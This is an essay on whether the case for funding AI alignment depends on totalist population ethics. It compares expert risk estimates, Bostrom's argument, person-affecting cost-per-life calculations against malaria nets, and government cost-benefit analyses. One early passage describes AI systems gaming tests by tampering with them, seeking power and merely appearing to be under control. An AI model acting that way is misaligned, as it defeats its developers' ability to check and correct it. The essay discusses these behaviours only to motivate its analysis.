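# Does the case for AI alignment depend on totalist population ethics?

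## The argument from the size of the future, and the views that reject it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The gravest worry about misaligned AI is an AI catastrophe, in which it kills most people or permanently takes control from humanity. The best-known argument for putting alignment ahead of other good causes is based on the size of the future. Humanity might last for millions of years and include far more people than have lived so far, and a catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those lives. The argument depends on totalism, a position in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with the value of adding people to the world. According to totalism, an outcome's value is the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives, so extra good lives add value.

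Many people reject totalism. They care about making people happy but don't think that extra happy lives add value. Suppose a donor with this view could give money this year to either malaria nets or alignment research. Should they still put alignment first?

### Misalignment, and how likely a catastrophe is

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming in their goals directly. They adjust a system's internal settings until its outputs score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A coding system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system. The fear of catastrophe concerns systems far more capable than people, which might push a flawed objective to an extreme, drift from their original goals, seek power, or only appear to be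 under control. Kauk (2026) calls these possibilities "rogue AI" in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. In the most recent survey of them, reported on November 7 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. That finding concerns policy, and the usual source for probabilities is still *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a further round in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI causes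 human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Kauk reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

Individual researchers who spoke publicly in the autumn of 2026 mostly gave higher figures than that median. In September Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown comes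 first. On October 23 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, said one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Others, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave no number. Christiano spoke only of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, in a statement covered on September 10 by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

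Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes over different periods, one holds only if nobody intervenes, and people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it and speak up about it. Double-digit estimates are also not new. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records an estimate of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023, and one of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization.

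Sceptics tend to object to giving numbers at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support them, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards AI doom as a story that the industry itself has imposed. The closest thing to a sceptical estimate comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Kauk notes that their estimates are roughly a tenth of those given by experts in the field. A tenth of the researchers' median would be 0.5%, which is rough because it combines two studies, but it will do for the bottom of the range. Many AI researchers are also fairly optimistic about the technology as a whole. In a University College London poll from the summer of 2024, which Tech Brew (2025) described, 54% of more than 4,200 researchers saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw the reverse. Someone can see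 more benefits than risks and still accept a 5% chance of disaster.

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the humans' did. This result adds little evidence, because the models' training data probably include the human surveys, and Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments.

The estimates blur the differences between extinction, a lasting collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of control. These differences matter a good deal if we reject totalism, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for keeping the probabilities separate. Someone who counts only harm to people now alive will give great weight to extinction, but may give much less to a slow loss of control in which nobody dies early. The survey question combines extinction with loss of control, so its 5% is probably too high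 as an estimate of extinction alone.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

The classic statement of the argument from the size of the future is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He sets out to show what a utilitarian, someone who wants to maximize well-being, should care about most.

1. The resources within reach are enormous. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If computers ran simulated minds instead, with 10⁴² operations per second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind, it could hold 10³⁸.
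2. The people living there would have lives worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives usually are, and a civilization able to settle galaxies could presumably provide the minimum conditions.
3. Each of those lives adds its well-being to the value of the outcome, whenever somebody lives it and however many others there are. This is the step that needs totalism, or something close to it.
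4. Delay is therefore very costly. Each second by which humanity postpones settling the supercluster forgoes more than 10¹³ lives on the biological estimate, and about 10²⁹ on the computational one.
5. Never settling it at all is far worse than settling it late. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a fall of one percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By existential risk Bostrom means the risk of an event that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.
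6. A utilitarian ought to maximize expected value, meaning value weighted by probability. The instruction to maximize expected well-being then shrinks to a simpler one, to minimize existential risk.

In the paper, "waste" refers to the value lost through delay (step 4). Later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" for the loss in step 5, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term. The six steps are not specific to AI. An argument for alignment also needs the premises that misaligned AI makes up a large part of existential risk and that work done now can reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic even if totalism is granted, but the premise at issue here is totalism itself.

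The argument needs only part of totalism. Bostrom allows that well-being may include friendship, character and self-expression as well as pleasure, that future goods may count for somewhat less than present ones, and that part of what matters, such as diversity, may grow more slowly as the population rises. But the argument still requires some significant part of value to increase roughly in proportion to the number of lives. Anyone who thinks that extra happy lives add no value rejects this requirement, so on that view the figures in step 4 do not measure a loss.

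Bostrom addresses this difficulty in the last part of the paper. If we have obligations only to people who exist or will exist, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. With about six billion people alive in 2003, each losing an average of 40 years, the loss would be 240 billion years of life. Bostrom places this in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that someone who holds this view should treat existential risk as a "very important but not completely dominating concern". Where they should put their effort would depend on detailed calculations of where it would do the most good.

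Some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the advanced technology of the settled future, perhaps because researchers find a way to halt ageing. Bostrom thinks it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. If such people could live for what would feel like billions of years, their expected gain would be vast even at 1%. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age while waiting for the technology to become safe. Totalists should always choose safety over speed, but people who care only about those now alive have to balance the two, a trade-off that Bostrom modelled in detail in 2026.

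### The rival views on one table

The views that reject totalism differ from one another about as much as they differ from totalism. The invented example below has four possible outcomes and up to three groups of ten people, and nobody lived before them. The upper rows give each person's lifetime well-being, where zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The lower rows give each outcome's value under each view, and these values can be compared only within a row.

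| | Baseline | Future people helped | Happy lives added | Miserable lives added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people alive now | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| 10 future people who exist in every outcome | 50 each | 60 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| 10 extra people | none | none | 30 each | −30 each |
| Totalism | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Presentism | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Necessitarianism | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
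| Procreation asymmetry | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Average utilitarianism | 50 | 55 | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Critical-level view | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Variable-value view | 833 | 917 | 1,000 | 538 |

Presentism and necessitarianism are person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Presentism counts only people alive now, so it ranks all four outcomes equally. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose. It favours helping the second group, but it gives no weight to the extra people even when their lives are miserable, which many find hard to accept. The procreation asymmetry, which fits common intuition better, holds that adding bad lives makes the world worse but adding good lives does not make it better.

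The last three views in the table give weight to new people but calculate an outcome's value differently from totalism. Average utilitarianism values an outcome by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, so adding ten people at 30 to twenty at 50 makes the outcome worse, even though the ten are happy. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed level, here 10, from each person's well-being before adding up the results. A life at 30 therefore adds 20, while a life at 5 takes away 5, even though the person living it would be glad to be alive.

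On a variable-value view, each added good life contributes less as the population grows, and the total value that extra lives can add is limited. The table uses a simple version in which the value of *n* people is their average well-being multiplied by 100*n*/(100 + *n*), a multiplier that never exceeds 100. If there are twenty people at 50, adding ten at 30 raises the value from 833 to 1,000. If there are 10,000 people at 50, adding the same ten lowers the value slightly. The view therefore behaves much like totalism in a small population and like average utilitarianism in a large one.

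Real decisions complicate the second row of the table. In an example that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, a government must choose between depleting a natural resource quickly and conserving it. If it depletes the resource, people two hundred years later are worse off than people would have been under conservation. But the policy also changes who takes which job, who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so by then it has produced an entirely different set of people. Those suffering from the shortage would never have been born if the government had conserved the resource, so if their lives are worth living, the policy has harmed none of them. Most large choices change who is born, so a worse future may be worse for nobody in particular. This is called the non-identity problem.

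This matters for AI because, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, actions that significantly affect the future will usually lead to separate sets of people, which typically leaves no future person whose well-being the choice affects, apart from those already conceived. If one possible outcome is extinction, and so contains no future people, then no future person exists in every outcome, and the second row of the table is empty. On the question of extinction, necessitarianism is therefore almost equivalent to presentism, and it does not offer a way to protect future generations while rejecting totalism.

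### From the value of outcomes to the next dollar

All of these views rank outcomes, but a ranking doesn't determine what anyone should do without a rule for choosing. Bostrom's argument requires both the totalist ranking (step 3) and the duty to maximize (step 6), and critics can reject either. Average utilitarians reject the totalist ranking but usually keep the rule that one should bring about the best outcome available. A satisficer may accept the totalist row of the table in full and agree that the outcome worth 1,300 is the best, but still think it permissible to settle for 1,000 because 1,000 is good enough.

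For anyone who does weigh costs against benefits, one formula covers the views that assign a size to the loss:

*expected benefit per dollar = (fall in risk × loss averted) ÷ cost*

Population ethics affects how large a loss extinction would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme costing $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, from 5% to 4.99%. If extinction would cut 240 billion years from the lives of people alive today, as Bostrom estimates, the programme saves 24 million years in expectation, at about $42 each. A totalist who counted only the 10²³ biological people who could live in the supercluster in one century would get 10 billion expected lives for every dollar.

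The same formula shows why the expert estimates matter much more to some people than to others. If the programme removes the same share of the risk as before, but the risk starts at the sceptical 0.5%, the presentist's cost rises tenfold, to about $420 per year of life, which may be enough to change a decision. A factor of ten makes no practical difference to the totalist, because even a programme a million times less effective than assumed would still yield 10,000 lives per dollar. Totalism therefore makes the conclusion almost immune to doubts about the facts, but those doubts matter to anyone who rejects it. The hardest fact to establish is how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Hubinger, Turner and the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated only the size of the risk, and a donor has no reason to spend money on a high risk that money cannot reduce.

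People who call alignment a top priority mean at least three different things. The most modest claim is that alignment passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, meaning that its benefits, valued as a government would value them, exceed its costs. Many projects pass this test at the same time, including road safety and vaccination. A stronger claim is that alignment is the best use of the next dollar. This claim matters to a donor choosing between malaria nets and alignment research, and it can stop being true as the cheapest work is funded or another cause becomes more cost-effective. The strongest claim is that no realistic gain in health, wealth or justice could matter as much as even a tiny reduction in the risk.

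Bostrom's 2003 paper used totalism to support the strongest claim, which is about existential risk as a whole. It concludes that, for standard utilitarians, reducing that risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". No calculation based on 40 lost years per person supports that conclusion. People who deny that extra happy lives add value could still reach it if the lives of people now living might become astronomically long and good. But they would then have as much reason to hurry as to be careful.

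## Counting only people alive today: what a donor's money buys

A presentist can compare an alignment programme with malaria nets by what each costs per life, or year of life, saved. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) calculated this cost for reducing existential risk as a whole. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to find where money and time do the most good. Many of them assumed that existential risk mattered only to totalists.

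### Lewis's estimate

The sum has four steps.

1. In 2018 there were 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died at once, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life-years in all.
2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, which makes it 0.01% in any one year.
3. A project costing $1 billion a year lowers the risk by a hundredth of itself. In the year of the spending, the risk falls from 0.01% to 0.0099%, a fall of one in a million.
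4. One millionth of 247 billion is 247,000 life-years, which cost about $4,050 each.

Lewis's estimate is much higher, with a mean of $9,200 per life-year and a range from $1,500 to $26,000, because of how he handled uncertainty. He entered uncertain inputs as ranges (the hundredth in step 3 became a range of 0.5% to 2%) and ran a simulation. Dividing the $1 billion cost by the average number of life-years saved, about 330,000, gives only about $3,000 per life-year. But he calculated the cost per life-year in each run and then averaged those costs, so the runs in which the project achieved very little raised the mean.

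For example, suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 or 900,000 life-years. It saves 500,000 on average, or one per $2,000. Averaging the two possible costs per life-year, $10,000 and $1,111, instead gives about $5,600. A donor who wants to maximize the expected number of life-years saved should use the $2,000 figure. By the same reasoning, Lewis's headline figure makes his project look about three times worse than his model implies.

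The assumption that the money is spent every year matters even more. One reader assumed that a single payment of $1 billion would lower the risk for the whole century and got about $40 per life-year, close to the $42 in the invented example at the end of the previous section. Lewis replied that the project has to spend the money again every year. Even if one payment did lower the risk for a century, the benefit a presentist counts would be less than a hundred times as large, because many of the people alive at the start would have died of other causes before the later decades.

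Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is "a good buy" for a presentist, and a better one than the healthcare that rich countries buy at the margin. He thought it unlikely to be the best buy, since the best global health charities save life-years far more cheaply, and he added that we should be suspicious of a calculation that ranked one cause first on every moral view. He allowed that people who think the risk is unusually high, or unusually easy to reduce, might find their best opportunities in reducing it.

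The weakest input is the hundredth in step 3. Lewis adapted it from work by Millett and Snyder-Beattie on biological threats, so it is not direct evidence about alignment research. He regarded his figures as conservative by the standards of people who work on these risks, and several readers agreed. One of them had earlier assumed that AI posed a 10% risk within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would permanently remove a hundredth of that risk. Those assumptions give a cost of $125 per life.

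The estimate also assumes that a death is bad because of the years it takes away. Some presentists hold that a death matters less when the victim has weak psychological ties to their own future, a position associated with the philosopher Jeff McMahan. On this view, saving a two-year-old does less good than saving a twenty-year-old. This would reduce Lewis's total, but it would probably reduce the value of malaria nets by more, because they mostly save young children. Epicureans, who think death is not bad for the person who dies, have little reason to fund either cause.

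### The same sum with present figures

The world now has about 8.3 billion people. The table varies only the risk, keeping Lewis's 32.5 years and his assumption that $1 billion removes a hundredth of one year's risk. The second and third rows use the sceptical 0.5% and the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers, spread over 20 years for illustration. The last row uses Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within a decade.

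| Risk of extinction | Risk in one year | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% over a century (Lewis) | 0.01% | 8,300 | $120,000 | $3,700 |
| 0.5% over 20 years | 0.025% | 21,000 | $48,000 | $1,500 |
| 5% over 20 years | 0.25% | 210,000 | $4,800 | $150 |
| 10% over 10 years | 1% | 830,000 | $1,200 | $37 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in figures it updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 with nets. By the survey median, alignment work costs roughly as much per life saved as nets, and by Hubinger's estimate it costs less. Lewis's conclusion in 2018 depended heavily on his 1% figure.

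Counting years instead of lives makes alignment look somewhat worse, because a small child saved from malaria can expect many more than 32.5 further years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of both global health and AI safety. Its health grants must now save a year of healthy life for every $100, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Alignment narrowly misses that standard in the 5% row and easily meets it in the 10% row.

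### The break-even against nets

Lewis's hundredth is a guess, so we can instead ask how much $1 billion would have to achieve to match the nets. A price of $5,000 per life is reasonable. A grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). GiveWell expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, at about $5,000 each. Its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) puts this year's total grants at more than $1 billion.

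At that price, $1 billion spent on nets saves 200,000 lives, or about one in 41,500 of the 8.3 billion people alive today. The same amount spent on alignment work saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by about one in 41,500, or 0.0024 percentage points.

This threshold is the same at any level of risk, but it seems more demanding when the risk is lower. If the risk is 5%, each billion dollars must remove about one two-thousandth of it, so $20 billion would have to bring it down to 4.95%. If the risk is 0.5%, each billion must remove one two-hundredth. Lewis's project, which lowers the risk by 0.0001 percentage points per billion, falls short by a factor of 24. The Oxford Prioritization Project had also worked from a threshold before Lewis did. A reader of his post recalled its threshold for £10,000, which works out at about 0.003 percentage points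 per billion dollars.

Two corrections raise the threshold. At $100 per healthy year, $1 billion buys 10 million years, and matching that takes a cut in extinction risk of about 0.0037 percentage points. The threshold also assumes that everyone alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe happened. If it is decades away, some of them will have died first and the rest will have fewer years left to lose. Another correction lowers the threshold, but its size is harder to estimate. Work that prevents extinction may also prevent smaller disasters, and one of Lewis's readers would not have been surprised if this multiplied the benefit by ten. That reader was thinking of engineered pandemics, which are much more likely to kill 100 million people than to kill everybody. It is less clear that alignment research has such a large side benefit.

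### The dispute of 2022

Lewis's result raised the question of whether, if existing people are reason enough to worry about AI, advocates might do better to leave future generations out of the argument. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander recommended this for most audiences. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, requires people to accept disputed claims about their descendants in the year 30,000. Alexander preferred to tell anyone under about fifty that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know".

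Alexander also thought that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" rarely disagree about what to fund. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kall all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, a short-termist values each option at 100 million lives, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that real choices are ever so finely balanced. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. But he expected that spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million. Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument for a general readership in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about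 "longtermism"?*.

In August of that year, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) challenged that expectation. Alexander's threshold of $30 million to reduce risk by one in a million is equivalent to $3 billion to reduce it by 0.01 percentage points. A fund then under discussion aimed to achieve a reduction of that size for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's threshold was only three times the upper end of the specialists' target, and estimates in this field can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

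Lifland then compared causes by their cost per life saved, again counting only current lives. The estimates were $375 for AI, $450 per human-life equivalent for animal welfare, $1,000 for biological risk, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. The AI estimate was based on a guess by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would lower AI risk by 1%. Lifland interpreted this as 1% of the existing risk, assumed 30 years of spending, and used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the total risk. On those assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 8 million lives.

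That is nearly fourteen times the break-even, yet Lifland described the causes as approximately equal because the inputs are so uncertain. The first pass at biological risk gave $104,167 per life, and Lifland got $1,000 by taking the optimistic end of a hundredfold range. With errors that large, a twelvefold lead over nets is weak evidence of a real difference. Lifland concluded that anyone who ranks existential risk far above other causes must either care about future people or defend some non-obvious claims about how easily money reduces the risk.

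Replying in the discussion under Lifland's post, Alexander conceded that his own view depended on an intuition that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. A presentist can't appeal to that intuition. Lifland thought a pitch that left this reason out was to some extent intellectually dishonest, particularly when its audience might choose a career because of it.

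The philosopher William MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, worried instead that even if the two outlooks recommend the same work today, they were liable to diverge as more money went into reducing existential risk. People recruited through fear for their own lives might lose interest if AI progress slowed, or decide that the personal rewards of successful AI, perhaps including vastly longer lives, justified hurrying. Alexander seems right that nobody needs longtermism to find a 5% chance of dying alarming, but a donor alarmed by that risk could still do more good by buying bed nets.

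### Animals alive today

All of these sums leave out animals. A critic of Lewis's post pointed out that many events that could kill all humans would kill other creatures too, and that tens of billions of farmed animals and between 10¹³ and 10²² wild ones are alive today. If their lives are bad on average, as the critic believed, the suffering they would be spared could outweigh the human loss, in which case preventing extinction would do more harm than good. Even at the low estimate of 10¹³ wild animals, with only a month left each, the total is more than 800 billion animal-years, about three times the human total.

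Lewis replied that human survival could either increase or reduce animal suffering. Humans destroy wild habitat, so even intensive farming may reduce the total number of animals, and if humans vanished, wildlife might continue for perhaps another 100 million years. On a view that counts miserable future lives, human extinction might then increase suffering. He conceded that such estimates are too unstable to settle even the direction of the effect. He had only meant to show that existential risk keeps much of its importance on one popular view of population ethics. He also noted that GiveWell's analyses, like his, leave out the animals that the people it helps will eat.

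The critic fairly replied that a catastrophe might kill the animals as well, leaving no wildlife to suffer. But the objection is weaker under strict presentism, which neither side pointed out. A farmed chicken lives for between about 40 days and two years, and most small wild animals die young. If AI killed everything in 2040, it would kill hardly any of the animals alive in 2026 but most of the humans. The objection could reverse the result of a presentist's calculation only if the catastrophe were very close. It is much stronger on views that count the suffering of animals not yet born.

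The same short lives undermine Lifland's figure of $450 for animal welfare. Campaigns against cages mostly help hens that have not hatched yet, and a strict presentist gives those hens no weight.

### Falling returns and the next billion

Lifland's figure of $375 per life is an average over a large programme, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Commenting on Lifland's post, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but that the world would go on to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. Further donations would add to the end of that spending, where returns might be 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and nets would save lives for less over most of that range.

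Lifland was unsure that the early money had gone to the easiest ways to reduce risk, since alignment research had no settled methods and its past efforts, apart from building up the field, might not have done more good than harm. Lifland's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys the same reduction in risk, so an extra dollar achieves half as much once total spending has doubled.

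Budgets have since grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the main philanthropic funders, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, include work other than alignment and leave out spending by AI companies. If returns are logarithmic in the annual budget, an extra dollar in 2026 does about a third as much as it did in 2025.

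There may also be a shortage of people who can spend the money well. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of this money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet projects. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage. If it is roughly accurate, a small donor may achieve little for now by adding to the pool, while a capable person may achieve a lot by becoming a grantmaker.

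However, AI may be creating new uses for money. Resolution, which is trying to automate alignment research, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving this year. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. If so, money can buy research that previously had to wait for scarce experts, and returns could fall more slowly than Todd expected, or even rise for a time. Resolution has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but AI's recent results in mathematics make the premise credible.

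Returns to global health are falling too. When Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, it also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of health grants, which had been about one year of healthy life saved per $50. GiveWell expects its future grants to become less cost-effective because it funds the best opportunities first. In its hypothetical example, nets save a life for $5,000 in the worst-affected areas and $8,000 in the next ones. At $8,000, the break-even drops to 0.0015 percentage points.

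Nets and alignment differ most in the quality of their evidence. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) describes the evidence for nets as exceptionally strong, with many high-quality studies that consistently found a large effect. For alignment, the spending figures show only how much is spent, and the estimates of how much this reduces the risk are guesses. Besides the 80,000 Hours estimate, there is a model described under Lewis's post. It assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would cut the risk by one percentage point, and put the cost at about £2 per year of healthy life. One of its makers later said that the cost should have been at least 10 to 100 times higher, and that the assumption about effectiveness was "just pulled from the air".

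A presentist who puts the risk at 5% can reasonably believe that another well-spent billion would remove a two-thousandth of that risk. For that donor, it is reasonable to fund alignment ahead of bed nets. But the belief is a judgment, because nobody has measured how much the research reduces the risk. A donor who wants the kind of evidence that trials provide, or who puts the risk nearer 0.5%, has good reason to buy the nets.

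## Counting only people alive today: what a government should spend

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, anywhere in the world, has to compare alignment research with bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000. Governments mostly protect their own citizens, and rich ones will pay more than a thousand times as much to prevent a death. A government can therefore justify funding alignment research at a much higher cost per life saved than a charity can.

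### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks, not from the price of any particular person's life. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year less for a job with an annual risk of death that is lower by one in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them dies each year, and together they give up $10 million, so they value a statistical life at $10 million.

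American agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons of this kind, while European ones tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Regulators multiply the figure by the number of deaths a rule should prevent, discount benefits that arrive later, and compare the result with the rule's cost.

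### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An American alive today then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

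They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on a package of preventive measures, and assume this would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the resulting calculation, first on their cautious assumptions and then on the ones they find more reasonable.

| | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
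| Cut in each American's risk of death (five ninths of the line above) | 0.055 points | 0.28 points |
| American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 | 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Total value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Annual discount rate, over ten years | 7% | 3% |
| Total value after discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
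| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

The five ninths is 5 billion deaths divided by a world population of just under 9 billion. The discounting is deliberately harsh, because it assumes that the whole cost is due immediately and the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade.

Some of the people saved in 2035 will be children born after the programme starts, whom a strict presentist ignores. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which leaves a benefit of $517 billion on the cautious assumptions, still more than the cost. On the less cautious assumptions, the same adjustment lowers the ratio of benefit to cost from 20 to about 16.

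The cautious result holds only narrowly if we value years of life by the standards of health care. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the reduction in risk is worth about $412 billion, slightly more than the package costs. At $50,000, a benchmark American analysts still often cite, it is worth about half the cost.

The more generous result also has a weakness, because it assumes that the package would cut risk by a large amount. A cut of 0.5 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's 1.85% risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI combined, and even the cautious figure of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth. To make the smaller figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restatement is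 easier to judge than the original assumption, but it isn't evidence for it.

### The $10 billion for AI

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation but very little of the spending. Shulman and Thornley itemize $320 billion in costs before rounding up. About $300 billion of that is for protection against biological threats, including a national system for detecting new pathogens in waterways and sewage, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

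The biological measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. No AI disaster of comparable size has happened, so nobody can use past frequency to justify the AI spending in the same way. The whole package passes a cost-benefit test, but that is little evidence that its AI component would pass on its own.

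If lowering the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion would break even if it lowered that risk by about 0.0015 points, or 0.0019 if only Americans now alive count. Ord's 10% for the century comes to about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of the AI risk. If the risk is the sceptical 0.5%, spread over 20 years, it would have to remove 1/160.

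For the same $10 billion, a donor comparing alignment with bed nets needs a cut in risk of about 0.024 percentage points, some 16 times what the American government needs. The government can accept a smaller cut because it places such a high value on each life, even though it counts only one person in 25. For a country of 10 million people with the same value of life, the $400 billion package would be worth about $20 billion, so it would make sense only as part of a coalition that shared the cost.

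### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and lets the budget vary. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is larger. He calculates that, at $10 million per life, people should each be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

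That is what complete safety would be worth. To find how much to spend when money buys only partial safety, Jones imagines a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. With probability *δ(x)* everyone dies at the end of the period. Otherwise the person goes on to enjoy a future worth *V*, which *β* discounts to the present. The best level of spending satisfies

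*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more. Economists call such an equation a first-order condition. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, it can be rewritten as

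*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

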